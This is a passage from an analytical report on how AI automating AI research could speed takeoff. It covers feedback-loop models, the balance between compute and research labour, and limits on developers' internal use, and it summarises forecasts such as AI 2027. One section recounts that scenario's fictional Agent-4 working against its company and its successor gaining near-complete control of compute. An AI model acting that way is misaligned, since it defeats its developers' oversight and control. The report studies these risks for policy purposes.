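### If a law sets the share

The formula suggests that capping research inference would weaken the loop in proportion to the cut. Suppose a developer would choose to spend 3 billion of its 10 billion dollars on research inference, but a law allows it only 1 billion. S_K falls from 30 to 10 per cent, so the loop gain should fall by two thirds.

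But S_K equals the elasticity only when the developer is free to choose. Under the cap, its researchers would give up their least useful AI work first, and the inference they kept would be worth more than it cost. Raising it by 1 per cent would then add more than 0.1 per cent to research effort. How much more depends on how easily other inputs can replace AI researchers:

- In the standard textbook case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, the elasticity is a constant. It would still be 0.3 under the cap, and the loop gain would not fall at all.
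- If the other inputs are poor replacements, the loop gain would rise. The law would have made AI labour the scarcest input, and a more capable model would relieve the scarcity.
- If they are good replacements, the loop gain would fall, as the formula suggests.

Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that spending shares equal elasticities only when firms optimise, though they think the shares remain informative even when firms do not. Evidence on substitution is limited. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, could not settle how well research labour and compute replace each other.

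In all three cases the developer does less research than it would have chosen to, so progress is slower. The cap reduces research effort even where it leaves the feedback just as strong. A rule that kept better models out of research altogether would eliminate the feedback, because a rise in C would then add nothing to R.

The same difference between level and feedback appears in models that look further ahead. Ord sets out a common version in which AI already does all the research. AI labour is then the compute devoted to research multiplied by efficiency, K × A. Putting that in place of R in the Jones equation gives:

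dA/dt = K^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the return to research is above 1. K affects the speed but not the exponent on A, so with λ at 1, halving K makes every stage take twice as long but doesn't change whether growth accelerates. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from this fully automated case that feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of research. Their conclusion is more alarming than Cunningham and colleagues' mainly because they ask what happens after full automation, when there is no human share left to weaken the feedback.

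*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before full automation by dividing AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that people must do. Progress can feed back in two ways, by widening the share of tasks that AI can do or by getting more work out of each unit of inference compute on the tasks it already does. The paper shows that acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, and if only the range of tasks widens, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more and more of them.

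Each condition requires a ratio to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the range of tasks (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulated draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the draws come from ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The efficiency ratio was lower in 80 per cent of draws, so the supply of AI labour looks like a tighter limit than the range of tasks AI can do.

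Neither of Tadepalli's conditions includes the amount of compute used to run AI researchers, though more of it makes progress faster. The share of tasks left to people matters a great deal. If people had to do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research to about six times what the staff would achieve alone, at the model's central value for how well tasks substitute for each other. If people had to do only a tenth, the limit would be more than 360 times. If tasks could not substitute for each other at all, Amdahl's law would apply and the limits would be 2 and 10 times.

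In these models, takeoff does depend on internal use, but different aspects of that use matter in different ways. The amount of inference used for research mostly affects the pace of progress. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends more on what work the developer gives to AI and whether it uses each better model for that work.

### Which abilities feed back

The feedback loop requires only that models be good at improving algorithms, not that they be useful across the economy. But Cunningham and colleagues' calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many kinds of test. If models are improving faster at AI research than at everything else, a one-point gain on the index will bring a larger increase in help with AI research than it used to, and an estimate of the feedback's strength based on past gains will be too low.

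Algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while broad capability does not, if models quickly surpass people at optimising code but lack the data to improve at messier work. A developer might then have a fast internal feedback loop while its products remain fairly ordinary. Cunningham and colleagues expect any such narrow acceleration to reach mathematics and software too, since answers there are easy to check. They also acknowledge that a narrow system might discover a method that quickly improves everything else.

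Even within AI research, models will help with some parts more than others, so progress could speed up for a while and then slow down. Imagine that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, so efficiency does not even double. Further progress on the cheaper process can save at most another 0.1 units. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, low-level code that uses a chip at half its potential can become at most twice as fast.

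METR researchers found this kind of levelling off in an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues discuss. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train fastest. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their performance flattened after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one small task, so it is only suggestive. If it holds more widely, a developer that keeps raising its inference share will soon gain little from the extra spending.

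The main calibration leaves out one effect that would strengthen the loop. Better algorithms make models cheaper to run as well as more capable, so the same chips can supply more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add this second feedback loop in an appendix and find that it could make acceleration self-sustaining even where the first loop alone would not. Tadepalli's pooled estimate has inference efficiency improving by a factor of about 2.5 a year, not much slower than the tripling Cunningham and colleagues assume for training. If the two improved equally fast and responded equally to research effort, the S_K needed for the loop to sustain itself would fall from about 51 to about 34 per cent, with γ at 0.3. The NanoGPT result counts against a large effect, because extra AI researchers add little once they have run out of easy improvements.

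### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold from the mathematics of stability. Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, asks what happens to a small extra improvement in AI's research ability. If it leads to a larger improvement in the next development cycle, it will grow from cycle to cycle, much as an infection spreads when each patient infects more than one other person. If it leads to a smaller one, it will die away. He therefore defines a reproduction number:

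reproduction number = closure × gain / hardening

Gain is how much a small rise in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing limited the effect. Hardening is how quickly further improvements get harder. Closure is the fraction of the potential gain that remains after losses in the development pipeline.

Closure is the part that depends most directly on how a developer uses its models. A model may propose an excellent training method, but the method improves the next model only if somebody tests it, finds the compute to run it and builds it into the training process. Burtsev stresses that closure is different from autonomy. A laboratory with many people in the process can have high closure if they check and adopt the AI's work efficiently. If most of a fully autonomous system's output fails evaluation, its closure can be low. Requiring humans to approve every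 change would therefore slow the loop only if they rejected good work or could not keep up.

More money or compute can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. If one developer can do twice as much research as another, it takes each step forward in half the time. But each step still uses up as many easy ideas and returns as much extra help from AI, so the reproduction number is the same for both developers. This is equivalent to doubling every part of the budget in Cunningham and colleagues' model while S_K stays the same. The reproduction number is unaffected only in the simplest version of Burtsev's model, since extra compute could also raise closure, for instance by clearing a queue of untested ideas.

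The length of a development cycle also limits the feedback. However much research a developer does, an improvement can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it grows at most 2.25-fold in a year. According to Ord, AI capability can rise towards infinity at a fixed date, as some models predict, only if the generation time (the time round the loop) shrinks towards zero.

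In one of Burtsev's scenarios, gain is 3, closure starts at a half and hardening starts at 2, so the reproduction number is 0.75. As the models improve, closure rises and the number creeps above 1. It later drops back because hardening catches up. This brief episode still brings the arrival of superintelligence forward from 96 years to about 25. Another scenario never gets above 1 and still brings it forward to 74 years. The dates mean little, because no data yet pin down gain, closure or hardening and Burtsev picked the values to show different kinds of behaviour. They do show that feedback below the threshold can matter a lot over a long period. (He also models several developers at once, whose shared improvements can amplify even when no single developer's do.)

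Fast progress is therefore poor evidence about the reproduction number. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI, is compatible with a number above or below 1. Giving agents to a whole research staff raises the pace once, even if each later improvement adds less than the one before. To tell whether the number is above or below 1, one would need to know how much each gain in research ability added to the next over several generations of models.

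## Would a shortage of compute make limits on AI research labour irrelevant?

A common objection to limiting AI research labour is that a shortage of chips, not researchers, holds AI research back. Testing a new training method requires training models with it, and a thousand extra AI researchers can't speed that up if every chip is already busy. They would mostly lengthen the queue of experiments. If so, limiting their use would barely slow takeoff.

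Whether a compute shortage would make limits on AI research labour irrelevant depends on how well labour can replace compute for experiments, and the evidence on that is contradictory. Even if they are poor substitutes, the limits are irrelevant only while labour is abundant relative to chips. If a limit holds back AI labour while a developer keeps buying chips, labour becomes the scarce input.

### What ten times the labour is worth

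Economists usually describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. With equal weights on research labour, L, and experiment compute, E, research effort is:

R = (½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a developer that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E, a Cobb-Douglas function.

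When a developer's human staff and experiment compute each count as 1, R is also 1. If AI then raises its research labour to 10 while its experiment compute stays the same, and σ is 0.5 (so ρ is −1), R rises to 1 / (½ × 0.1 + ½), or about 1.8. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Research effort with twice the labour | With ten times the labour | With unlimited labour |
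|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.2 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.3 | No ceiling |

By the same calculation, removing the AI labour would cut research effort by 45 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, by 68 per cent at 1 and by 77 per cent at 2. The 45 per cent loss is large even though chips severely limit that developer, so complementarity alone is not enough to support the objection. The AI labour would be nearly worthless only if the elasticity were close to zero. At 0.1, for example, ten times the labour adds only 8 per cent to research effort.

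### How much compute goes to experiments

Developers spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. It put total spending on that compute at about 5 billion dollars, based on press reports of documents meant for investors. It then used the number of chips, the length of the runs and rental prices to estimate the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced around that time. The 10 per cent figure is rough, partly because the documents included projections for the last quarter of the year and Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over time.

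Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their spending when they went public. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final runs at 22.6 per cent of this spending for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai. Both companies spent far less than OpenAI, so the pattern isn't limited to the largest developers.

The rest of the spending covered experiments, but also synthetic data, which developers make by running finished models, and training models that they never released. Some of this spending may therefore have been closer to AI labour than to experiment compute.

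Other inputs might also be able to replace some compute even if compute takes a large share of the budget. A household may spend a third of its food budget on bread and still switch to rice when bread gets more expensive. Denain and Wu point out that research tends to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because chips sit idle between experiments, jobs fail and people stop to debug. More attentive labour could recover some of that lost time without new chips.

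### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to measure the elasticity at AI developers. They collected figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The price of compute fell sharply relative to researchers' wages over that decade, and they estimated σ from how much the companies' compute per employee rose as a result.

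The first version measures compute as the raw amount of calculation and estimates an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second accounts for how larger models may need larger experiments. If the final training run grows tenfold, a trial at a hundredth of its size also needs ten times as much compute. The second version therefore divides research compute by training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The estimate then drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace these experiments at all.

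The two versions give different answers because the price of raw compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Over the same period, companies devoted a growing share of their spending to compute. Judged by the falling price of compute, they seem to have been replacing labour with it, but judged by the rising price of experiments, they seem to have been paying more for something they could not do without.

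The data don't show which of these readings is right, and the second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company and in every year. They took this figure from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. On this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and when they hold training compute constant, only headcount varies. The headcounts also combine researchers with sales staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed much.

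The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. The paper describes the results of its checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make compute and research labour complements rather than substitutes.

The elasticity matters for whether acceleration can sustain itself, as well as for the pace of research. Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions for an explosion in algorithmic progress once AI can replace human researchers completely and the stock of chips stays fixed:

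- If σ is above 1, the return to research (λ/β in the Jones equation) must exceed 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, the return must exceed 1 after multiplying it by labour's weight in research. With a weight of one third, even a return of 2.1 shrinks to 0.7, and progress slows down.
- If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling. Progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, and in that case a fixed human staff could have set off an explosion without AI.

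In Tadepalli's model, 49 per cent of simulated draws led to self-sustaining acceleration. The model leaves out limits on experiment compute, though Tadepalli notes that such compute could be a strong complement to labour. The 49 per cent figure therefore applies only if experiment compute isn't a bottleneck.

### What AI researchers expected

Another way to estimate the bottleneck is to ask people who run experiments. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked about a fully automated company with 30 AI copies of each employee, each working at 30 times human speed. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, but its experiment compute would grow only at the usual rate.

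Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said their field already had a backlog of jobs waiting for chips. Even so, estimates of the speed-up across the interviews ranged from 2 to 20 times. The most cautious researcher expected three years of progress to take two years, and thirty years to take ten. The most optimistic expected sixty years of progress in three. Another thought progress would be ten times faster at first but only about three times faster over a decade's worth of progress, which makes sense if the easiest improvements run out.

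In the equal-weights formula, 900 times the labour doubles research effort if σ is 0.5 and multiplies it by 20 if σ is about 0.93. So the researchers' answers suggest that labour and compute are complements, but not so strict that the extra labour is useless. These values of σ are only approximate, because the formula leaves out the fact that ideas get harder to find, and allowing for that would raise them.

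Much of the researchers' disagreement was about small experiments. One researcher said experiments would go 5 per cent faster if AI ran them at a smaller scale wherever possible, while another said ten times faster. The lower estimate is reasonable if competent people already choose the scale well, and the higher one if most experiments are larger than they need to be.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they knew through professional contacts, so the sample is small and probably unrepresentative. The interviews also took place almost a year before Anthropic released its coding agent. In addition, the scenario gave the company extra chips to run the AI copies, whereas a real developer would have to take those chips from other uses, perhaps from the experiments themselves.

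### Getting more out of the same chips

Eth and Davidson think software progress alone could plausibly keep accelerating, despite two major obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and each new generation of AI may take months to train. They mainly argue that better algorithms weaken both obstacles. For example, between 2012 and 2017 the compute needed to run a leading image-recognition system at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18. If a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models.

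Someone who believes in the bottleneck can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest models, and that their number doesn't rise if developers use efficiency gains to build bigger models. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. If near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is a good argument against the most extreme version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew enormously over the same decade and may have made up for the missing experiments.

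Better researchers could also choose better experiments. They could drop a misconceived question before using any chips on it, stop a failing run on its first day, or learn from one trial what now takes three. The interviewees disagreed about how much this would help. Some thought good researchers already choose their experiments nearly as well as anyone could. Others suspected a few experiments provide most of the value, so choosing better could make a large difference.

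All of this works best if results from small models hold for large ones. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson calls this a key crux in the debate. The interviewees mentioned techniques that fail on small models but work on large ones. Training on human feedback, for instance, may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-3. Epoch AI reported in February 2026 that much of the measured progress in efficiency might come from a handful of "scale-dependent" changes, which help more as training runs get larger. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, for the first stage of training, efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at the frontier.

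If so, some of the progress that seems to come from clever research is actually due to larger training runs. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would lose this source of progress even if it had unlimited AI labour. A limit on AI labour would leave it largely intact as long as training runs could keep growing.

### Why old data say little about abundant AI labour

People who expect a tight bottleneck often borrow an elasticity of substitution from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing is 0.7. If research labour and compute get equal weight, that elasticity caps the pace of AI progress at about six times today's, however many AI researchers a company has. Other economic estimates put the cap between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

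Forethought's note on bottlenecks gives several reasons for treating these numbers as weak evidence. The ratio of labour to capital usually varies only about twofold in the underlying data, while automated research could raise labour a thousandfold. Long-run estimates tend to be higher than short-run ones, perhaps because companies take time to reorganise around whatever has become abundant. The estimates also account for the number of workers but not for workers becoming smarter. The note cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

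The narrow range of the data makes the elasticity very hard to estimate. When labour doubles in the equal-weights example, research effort rises to 1.3, 1.4 or 1.5 times its original level depending on the elasticity, and these differences are too small to detect in any realistic data. With ten times the labour, it rises to between 1.8 and 4.3 times. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would help to show how much each input matters, but they would have to be implausibly precise to reveal the elasticity. A question about ten times the researchers would be more useful for that.

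The Forethought note concludes that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. If ρ is −0.2, research can reach at most 32 times today's pace without more compute. The note therefore predicts that compute will matter little early in an intelligence explosion and perhaps a lot later on. It is debatable whether the early effect is small, because with a thousand times the labour, research effort rises about 32-fold if ρ is 0 but only about 10-fold if it is −0.2. The note also rejects low ceilings partly because conversations with AI researchers made them seem implausible, which is weaker evidence than measurement. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that training efficiency rises at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

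Newer evidence from inside a developer is just as hard to interpret. METR's estimates imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In the equal-weights formula, that speed-up could come from five times the research labour at an elasticity of 0.5, or from less than three times at an elasticity of 1 or more. Without a reliable figure for how much AI has added to Anthropic's research labour, we can't infer the elasticity from the speed-up. But it is still evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that extra labour achieves almost nothing.

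### When a million researchers get in each other's way

Research can also be limited by how much of it can be done in parallel, regardless of how many chips a developer owns. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doing the same research twice is mostly worthless. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second identical paper adds no new discovery. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

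Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. However many there are, they can't double it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and then repeat the process. He calls the tools and methods for spreading such work across many researchers "parallelization technology". In his model, either the available research inputs or this technology limits effective research effort, whichever is scarcer.

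Trammell gives two reasons for the limit in AI research. First, many calculations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten any single experiment, though faster chips would. Second, researchers must avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. AI researchers should find this easier than people do, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly, and Trammell expects a large one-time improvement when they take over the research. But today's AI systems also tend to share biases, so a large team of them may explore fewer directions than a human team of the same size.

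Growth after full automation then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of AI researchers, the usual models of an explosion still apply. If it improves more slowly than that supply grows but faster than other technology, the explosion is slower. If it only sustains ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Nobody has measured which case applies. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

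This limit mainly concerns the number of researchers. A smarter model could still speed up research even if another million copies of the old one could not. So if adding parallel workers helps little, a cap on how much inference goes to research might remove only agents that were contributing little, while a rule that kept the newest models out of research could still have a large effect.

### Limiting labour or limiting experiments

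The elasticity determines which kind of limit would slow research more. In the table below, the developer starts with ten times its original research labour and one unit of experiment compute. The second and third columns compare removing all the AI labour with cutting experiment compute by nine tenths. The last column shows the effect of removing the AI labour after experiment compute has also grown tenfold.

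| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Loss of research effort from removing AI labour | Loss from cutting experiment compute by nine tenths | Loss from removing AI labour after compute has grown tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 89% | 82% |
| 1 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 77% | 30% | 57% |

The harder it is to replace compute with labour, the less a limit on AI labour slows research and the more a limit on experiments does. A government that doesn't know this elasticity could limit both. Halving both inputs halves research effort whatever the elasticity, because the formula has constant returns to scale. Requiring developers to use a minimum amount of compute to serve customers would come close to limiting both equally, since it would leave fewer chips for running experiments and for running AI researchers.

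If the AI systems doing research spend most of their time waiting for chips, a developer would lose little progress by giving them up. A company therefore can't consistently argue that a limit on AI labour would be useless because compute is the bottleneck and also that the limit would cripple its research.

The last column is the most relevant to a limit that lets training and commercial products continue. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, roughly three times its budget for 2025. If part of that growth goes to experiments while a law limits AI research labour, the developer will have compute for more experiments than its staff can design and interpret. At an elasticity of 0.5, removing the AI labour then reduces research effort by 82 per cent instead of 45 per cent. The harder it is to replace research labour with compute,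 the more such a limit would matter as the chips accumulate.

A limit on AI labour would also free the chips that ran it. Suppose AI does all the research labour, σ is 1, and a developer splits its research chips equally between AI researchers and experiments. A rule then cuts the AI researchers' share to 10 per cent of those chips. Research effort falls by 55 per cent if the freed chips go to customers, but by only 40 per cent if they go to experiments. A limit on AI labour would therefore reduce research effort more if it also stopped developers from using the freed chips for experiments.

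A strict limit on experiment compute would slow ordinary products as well as takeoff, because developers use the same experiments to prepare their next commercial model. Final training runs would still be legal, but developers would know less about how to make them succeed.

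## What do scenario forecasts assume about automated researchers inside companies?

The best-known takeoff scenario, AI 2027, assumes that a company keeps its strongest models to itself and uses only about 6 per cent of its compute to run hundreds of thousands of copies that do AI research. In the scenario, most of the acceleration after early 2027 comes from this internal use, although a shortage of compute for experiments limits what the copies achieve. Other forecasters and researchers mostly agree that companies will use their models this way, but they disagree about how much it will speed up research.

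### The sequence in AI 2027

Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecaster Eli Lifland and three co-authors published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. A "progress multiplier" measures how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's work on algorithms. With a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments.

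| Date in the story | Model doing research inside | Copies | Progress multiplier | OpenBrain's best public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Not stated | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Not stated | 3 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 at 30 times human speed | 4 | Agent-1 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 250,000 | 10 | Agent-1 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Not stated | 25 | Agent-3-mini |
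| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 at 50 times human speed | 50 | Agent-3-mini |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | 400,000 | Not stated | Agent-3-mini |

At first OpenBrain both sells Agent-1 and uses it for research. A gap between its internal and public models opens in January 2027, when it withholds Agent-2 from the public. It cites the model's dangers, but it also wants to concentrate on its own research. About 200 employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do. The British government's AI safety institute doesn't, because OpenBrain had promised it access before "deployment" and defined that word to mean external deployment only. In July, as rivals catch up to where OpenBrain was in January, the company releases Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper.

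The turning point in AI 2027 is OpenBrain's decision about whether to keep using Agent-4 internally. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against it. They want to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a Chinese rival is two months behind. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then builds Agent-5. By the time the public can use Agent-5, in 2028, it has nearly complete control of OpenBrain's compute.

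### How much of this comes from compute

Up to the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extrapolates existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. OpenBrain trains Agent-0, its public model of late 2025, with 50 times as much computation as GPT-4, and its new data centres can train a model with ten times as much as Agent-0. From 2027, research by AI systems becomes the main source of acceleration.

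The multiplier applies only to algorithms, while compute continues to grow at its normal rate. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. A fourfold speed-up in algorithms therefore only about doubles the overall pace, and the tenfold speed-up projected for June 2027 raises it about fivefold.

The scenario also assumes that limited compute holds back automated researchers. In March 2027 OpenBrain's AI workforce matches 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. In September the company is still short of compute for experiments. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has stolen Agent-2 and gets a large boost from using it for research, but still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has half the compute.

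*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplies the scenario's hardware figures. Dean expects the compute of the leading company, OpenBrain, to grow 3.4-fold a year, partly from growth in the world's supply of chips and partly from the company's rising share of them. In 2027, OpenBrain uses 35 per cent of its compute for experiments, 20 per cent for generating training data, about 20 per cent each for training and for serving customers, and 5 to 10 per cent for running automated researchers. Customers therefore get at least twice as much inference compute as the automated researchers that drive takeoff, and a rule capping research inference at 10 per cent of total compute would not have constrained OpenBrain.

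Dean warns that this split depends heavily on the scenario's rapid gains in capability, so it isn't independent evidence for them. Some of the figures also disagree with each other:

- The story says that 200,000 copies of Agent-3 amount to 50,000 superhuman coders, or four copies per coder. A note says each coder needs about eight copies, which would make 25,000.
- OpenBrain uses 25 per cent of its compute for experiments in June 2027, while Dean's projection for the year is 35 per cent.
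- A note on training Agent-4 gives OpenBrain computing power equal to 100 million Nvidia H100 chips. Dean expects the whole world to have that much at the end of 2027, and the story gives OpenBrain a fifth of the world's compute.

Only the last of these matters much. With a fifth of the chips, Agent-4's three-week training run would take about fifteen weeks, delaying Agent-4 from September to around December.

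### From a story to a calculation

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long takeoff would last if a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027. It defines a superhuman coder as AI that matches a company's best coder at 30 times the speed, and that the company can run at 30 copies per human researcher on 5 per cent of its compute. The next milestone extends this definition from coding to all AI research. The last two are a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human at AI research, and artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

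Forecasters first guess how long each step would take human researchers without help from AI. They then divide that time by a multiplier that rises as the AI improves.

| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Years to the next milestone with human researchers only (median) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
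| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The first step would take people about four years, or about four months with a multiplier that climbs from 5 to 25. The three steps total 118 years of human research, which the forecast fits into 13 months.

This part of the forecast depends almost entirely on internal research use. It assumes that training compute does not grow, and it does not rely on revenue from customers. The multiplier compares a project that uses AI for research with the same project barred from doing so. If a company used a superhuman coder but never let anything better do research, the multiplier would stay at 5 and the 118 years would shrink only to about 24. This estimate is rough, because adding medians is imprecise and more compute would shorten the time, but it shows that most of the forecast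 speedup comes from letting each better model do the research.

The inputs are mostly educated guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that with the superhuman coder, coding gets about 100 times faster, but people still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. They judge that research as a whole would go five times faster. If only humans did the research, their 80 per cent interval for the last step would run from 2.4 years to a million years. The interval for when superintelligence arrives runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch put the first step at 0.55 years, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

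The scenario's dates were also earlier than its creators expected. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had moved to 2028 by publication, and that other team members had later medians, some in the early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

The team has since replaced its calculation with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers both the arrival of automated research and the takeoff after it. In the model, AI first automates coding, up to a milestone called the Automated Coder, and then research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. Finally, each advance in AI speeds up the next until AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The new model puts full automation of coding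 three to five years later than the old one did. A significant reason is that the team now expects smaller research speed-ups before that point. It still assumes that companies use their own models for research, but it thinks partial automation helps less.

METR's findings imply that Anthropic's overall progress sped up 1.7-fold, which allows a rough check on AI 2027's early multipliers. If AI speeds up only algorithms, and algorithms account for half of progress, this implies a multiplier between 2 and 2.5. AI 2027 gives the latest version of Agent-1 a multiplier of 2 by January 2027 and Agent-2 a multiplier of 3, so Anthropic in October 2026 was close to the scenario's schedule. But METR's wide range for the change in pace translates into multipliers from about 1.5 to 3.3. The match also provides little support for the later jumps to 25 and 250, for which there is no comparable evidence.

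### Anthropic's three futures

In June 2026 Anthropic described three ways AI development could go, without giving dates or probabilities.

In the first scenario, progress stalls, perhaps because scaling brings diminishing returns, good research judgement requires a new kind of model, or chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has levelled off so far. Even if progress did stall, it expects existing models to change the economy a great deal, with companies of 100 people increasingly able to do the work of 1,000.

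In the second scenario, AI does much of AI development while people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to this scenario. In the third scenario, AI systems design and build their own successors, and progress depends entirely on how much compute they have and how quickly they find ways to use it better.

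AI 2027 includes stages similar to both of the later futures. In June 2027, OpenBrain's best human researchers still contribute enough judgement that research would go half as fast without any humans. By September, its human staff can barely follow the work, and compute is the main constraint. A limit on AI researchers would constrain research in both cases, but in the third future, the AI systems might benefit more from additional chips than from additional copies of themselves.

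Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never developed good research judgement, because people could set directions while Claude did everything else. That seems too strong, because if setting directions is 5 per cent of the work and can't be sped up, Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up to 20 times. A twentyfold speed-up would still be enormous, but further gains would shrink as research approached that limit.

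### What AI researchers expect companies to do

These forecasts assume that companies will want to keep their best research models for themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers about this in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The others came from industry and nonprofits.

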